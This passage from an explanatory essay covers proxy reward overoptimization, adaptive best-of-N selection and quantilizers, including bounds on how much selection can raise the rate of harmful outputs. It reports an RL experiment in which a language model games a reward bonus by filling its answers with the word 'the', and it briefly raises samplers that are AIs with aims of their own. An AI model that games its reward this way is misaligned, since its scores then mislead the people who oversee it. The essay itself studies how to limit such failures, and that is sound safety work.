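In the sixth case in the middle row, the peak came much later, near the top of the range. So an error that contributes only a fifth of the variance can dominate selection at a few hundred draws, though it would hardly matter for a single draw.

Kwa and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a one-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The KL penalty adjusted automatically toward a target KL divergence of 0.5. At first the model wrote sensible text with a few extra uses of "the", but by the end it was filling its answers with the word and the proxy score had passed a billion. Capping the rewards would have prevented this.

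Real reward models looked much safer. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, and the scores that one of them gave to 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one they found in 1 per cent of answers would have taken 13.35 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Ordinary selection raises the score far more for the same number of nats, although a stronger search might find strings with higher scores.

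This doesn't explain Gao and colleagues' falling gold scores, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause a fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the true value. They describe a case where this limits selection even though the errors are light-tailed. Quality is normally distributed, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large, normally distributed errors for answers within one standard deviation of the average. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers with lucky errors, so hard selection can't raise quality much beyond one standard deviation above the average.

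### Adapting the selector to the scores

One response is to use the scores to decide how hard to select. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the shape of the upper tail separately for each prompt. They call a tail "heavy" when many answers score close to the maximum. These tails can't be heavy in Kwa and colleagues' sense, because the scores lie between 0 and 1. They assume that the share of answers within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ), so the share scoring above 0.9 rises from one in ten billion at κ = 0.1 to about 79 per cent at κ = 10.

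When high scores are rare, the method behaves like soft best-of-N and weights each candidate by e^(r/λ), where r is its score. As high scores become more common, it moves towards the linear weight 1 + r/λ. With λ = 0.1, a candidate scoring 1 gets 148 times the weight of one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times the weight under the linear rule. The linear rule closely resembles Huang and colleagues' cautious selector. The reasoning is that strong selection is worth the risk when good answers are hard to find, but when high scores are plentiful there is less to gain and more chance of picking an overrated answer.

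Hsu and colleagues tested the method with three language models and several proxies on three sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using up to 1,024 draws. With ordinary and soft best-of-N, accuracy typically rose and then fell as N increased. With the cautious selector, accuracy levelled off early. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy and avoided the fall. Results were similar on a test of human preferences, although another reward model supplied the "true" score.

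The method needs a fairly large batch because its estimate of the tail is noisy below about 50 draws. Its rule for converting κ into a weighting is a heuristic. A more fundamental limitation is that it uses only the proxy's scores. Two prompts can have identical score distributions even when the top answers are excellent on one and merely overrated on the other. The tail can show when selection would be risky if the proxy is wrong, but not whether the proxy is wrong.

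### Quantilizers and the limit on harm

Jessica Taylor took a different approach to this problem by guaranteeing something about harms that the score leaves out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) introduces her *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to an agent that maximizes a utility function. It gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

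A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades human traders ordinarily make. It ranks these actions by utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, which is the best 1 per cent when q = 0.01.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Suppose c(x) is the harm done by action x, and is never negative. Then

average harm under Q = Σ Q(x)·c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(x)·c(x)

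The quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows c or foresaw the particular harm. A maximizer has no such guarantee, because it may always choose an action that the trusted distribution takes once in a trillion times.

Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of 1/q, because of the inequality Q(x) ≤ N·P(x) proved earlier. Drawing until an output reaches the top share w is exactly a quantilizer with q = w. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that if we cap how many times more likely any action can become, quantilizing gives the highest utility possible under that cap. With normal scores and a cap of 1,000, a quantilizer gains 3.37 standard deviations on average, slightly more than the 3.24 gained by best-of-1,000.

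The amount of protection this gives depends on the sampler's own rate of harmful outputs. The next table compares the previous section's one-in-10,000 disaster with a much rarer one, for a system that selects the best of 1,000 draws and does so 1,000 times a day. The last two columns describe the worst case, in which the score ranks harmful outputs above all others.

| Harmful share of single draws | Harmful outputs a day without selection | Highest harmful share after selection | Harmful outputs a day after selection |
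|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.000001 | One in a million | 0.001 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 95 |

In the first row, even the worst possible score would cause only one harmful output about every three years. In the second, it would raise the rate from one every ten days to four an hour. The selection is equally strong in both rows, at no more than 5.9 nats. A system that changed only the frequency of harmful outputs could produce the same rise, from one in 10,000 to 9.5 per cent, with a KL divergence of just 0.56 nats.

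A limit on KL divergence alone would give much weaker protection against rare harms. If we knew only that a trained model was 5.9 nats from its starting point, an output that used to appear one time in a billion could now appear almost a third of the time. Best-of-N at the same divergence can't raise it above one in a million. A divergence of 5.9 nats allows the larger increase, though that doesn't mean training usually causes one.

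The main objection to the guarantee is that it depends on the base rate, and if that rate is unknown, so is 1,000 times it. Showing directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion draws without a single harmful output. Someone also has to recognise the harm in those draws, which may be difficult if an output does damage only much later. And if the sampler is a powerful AI with aims of its own, calling its distribution trusted assumes that the problem has already been solved.

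Even so, bounding the harm from best-of-N is easier than predicting what a maximizer would do, which requires imagining the most extreme action available to it. For the bound, one only needs to know how the sampler behaves without selection, and people may already have a long record of that. A model that answers a million questions a day makes three million draws in three days. If none was harmful, the base rate is probably below one in a million, and best-of-1,000 would be harmful at most about once in 1,000 runs. The bound also assumes the worst case, in which harmful answers always score highest. If harm is unrelated to the score, selection leaves its rate unchanged, and a selector that recognises harm can reduce it.

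The guarantee weakens quickly when selection is repeated, because the factors multiply. Twenty successive choices between two candidates allow a factor of about a million. The guarantee also doesn't rule out large consequences from a small change in probability, as with the sender who guesses a password. The average harm from a rare but enormous event may be unacceptable even before selection multiplies it.

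The bound on the gain from selection grows roughly with the square root of log N, while the bound on harm grows almost in proportion to N, which is a reason to keep N small. Suppose scores are normal, and one draw in ten million is a disaster as bad as losing 10,000 standard deviations of ordinary quality. In the worst case, each extra draw then adds about 0.001 standard deviations of expected harm. After subtracting that harm, best-of-10 gains 1.53 standard deviations, best-of-300 gains about 2.6, best-of-1,000 gains only 2.2, and best-of-10,000 loses more than 6.
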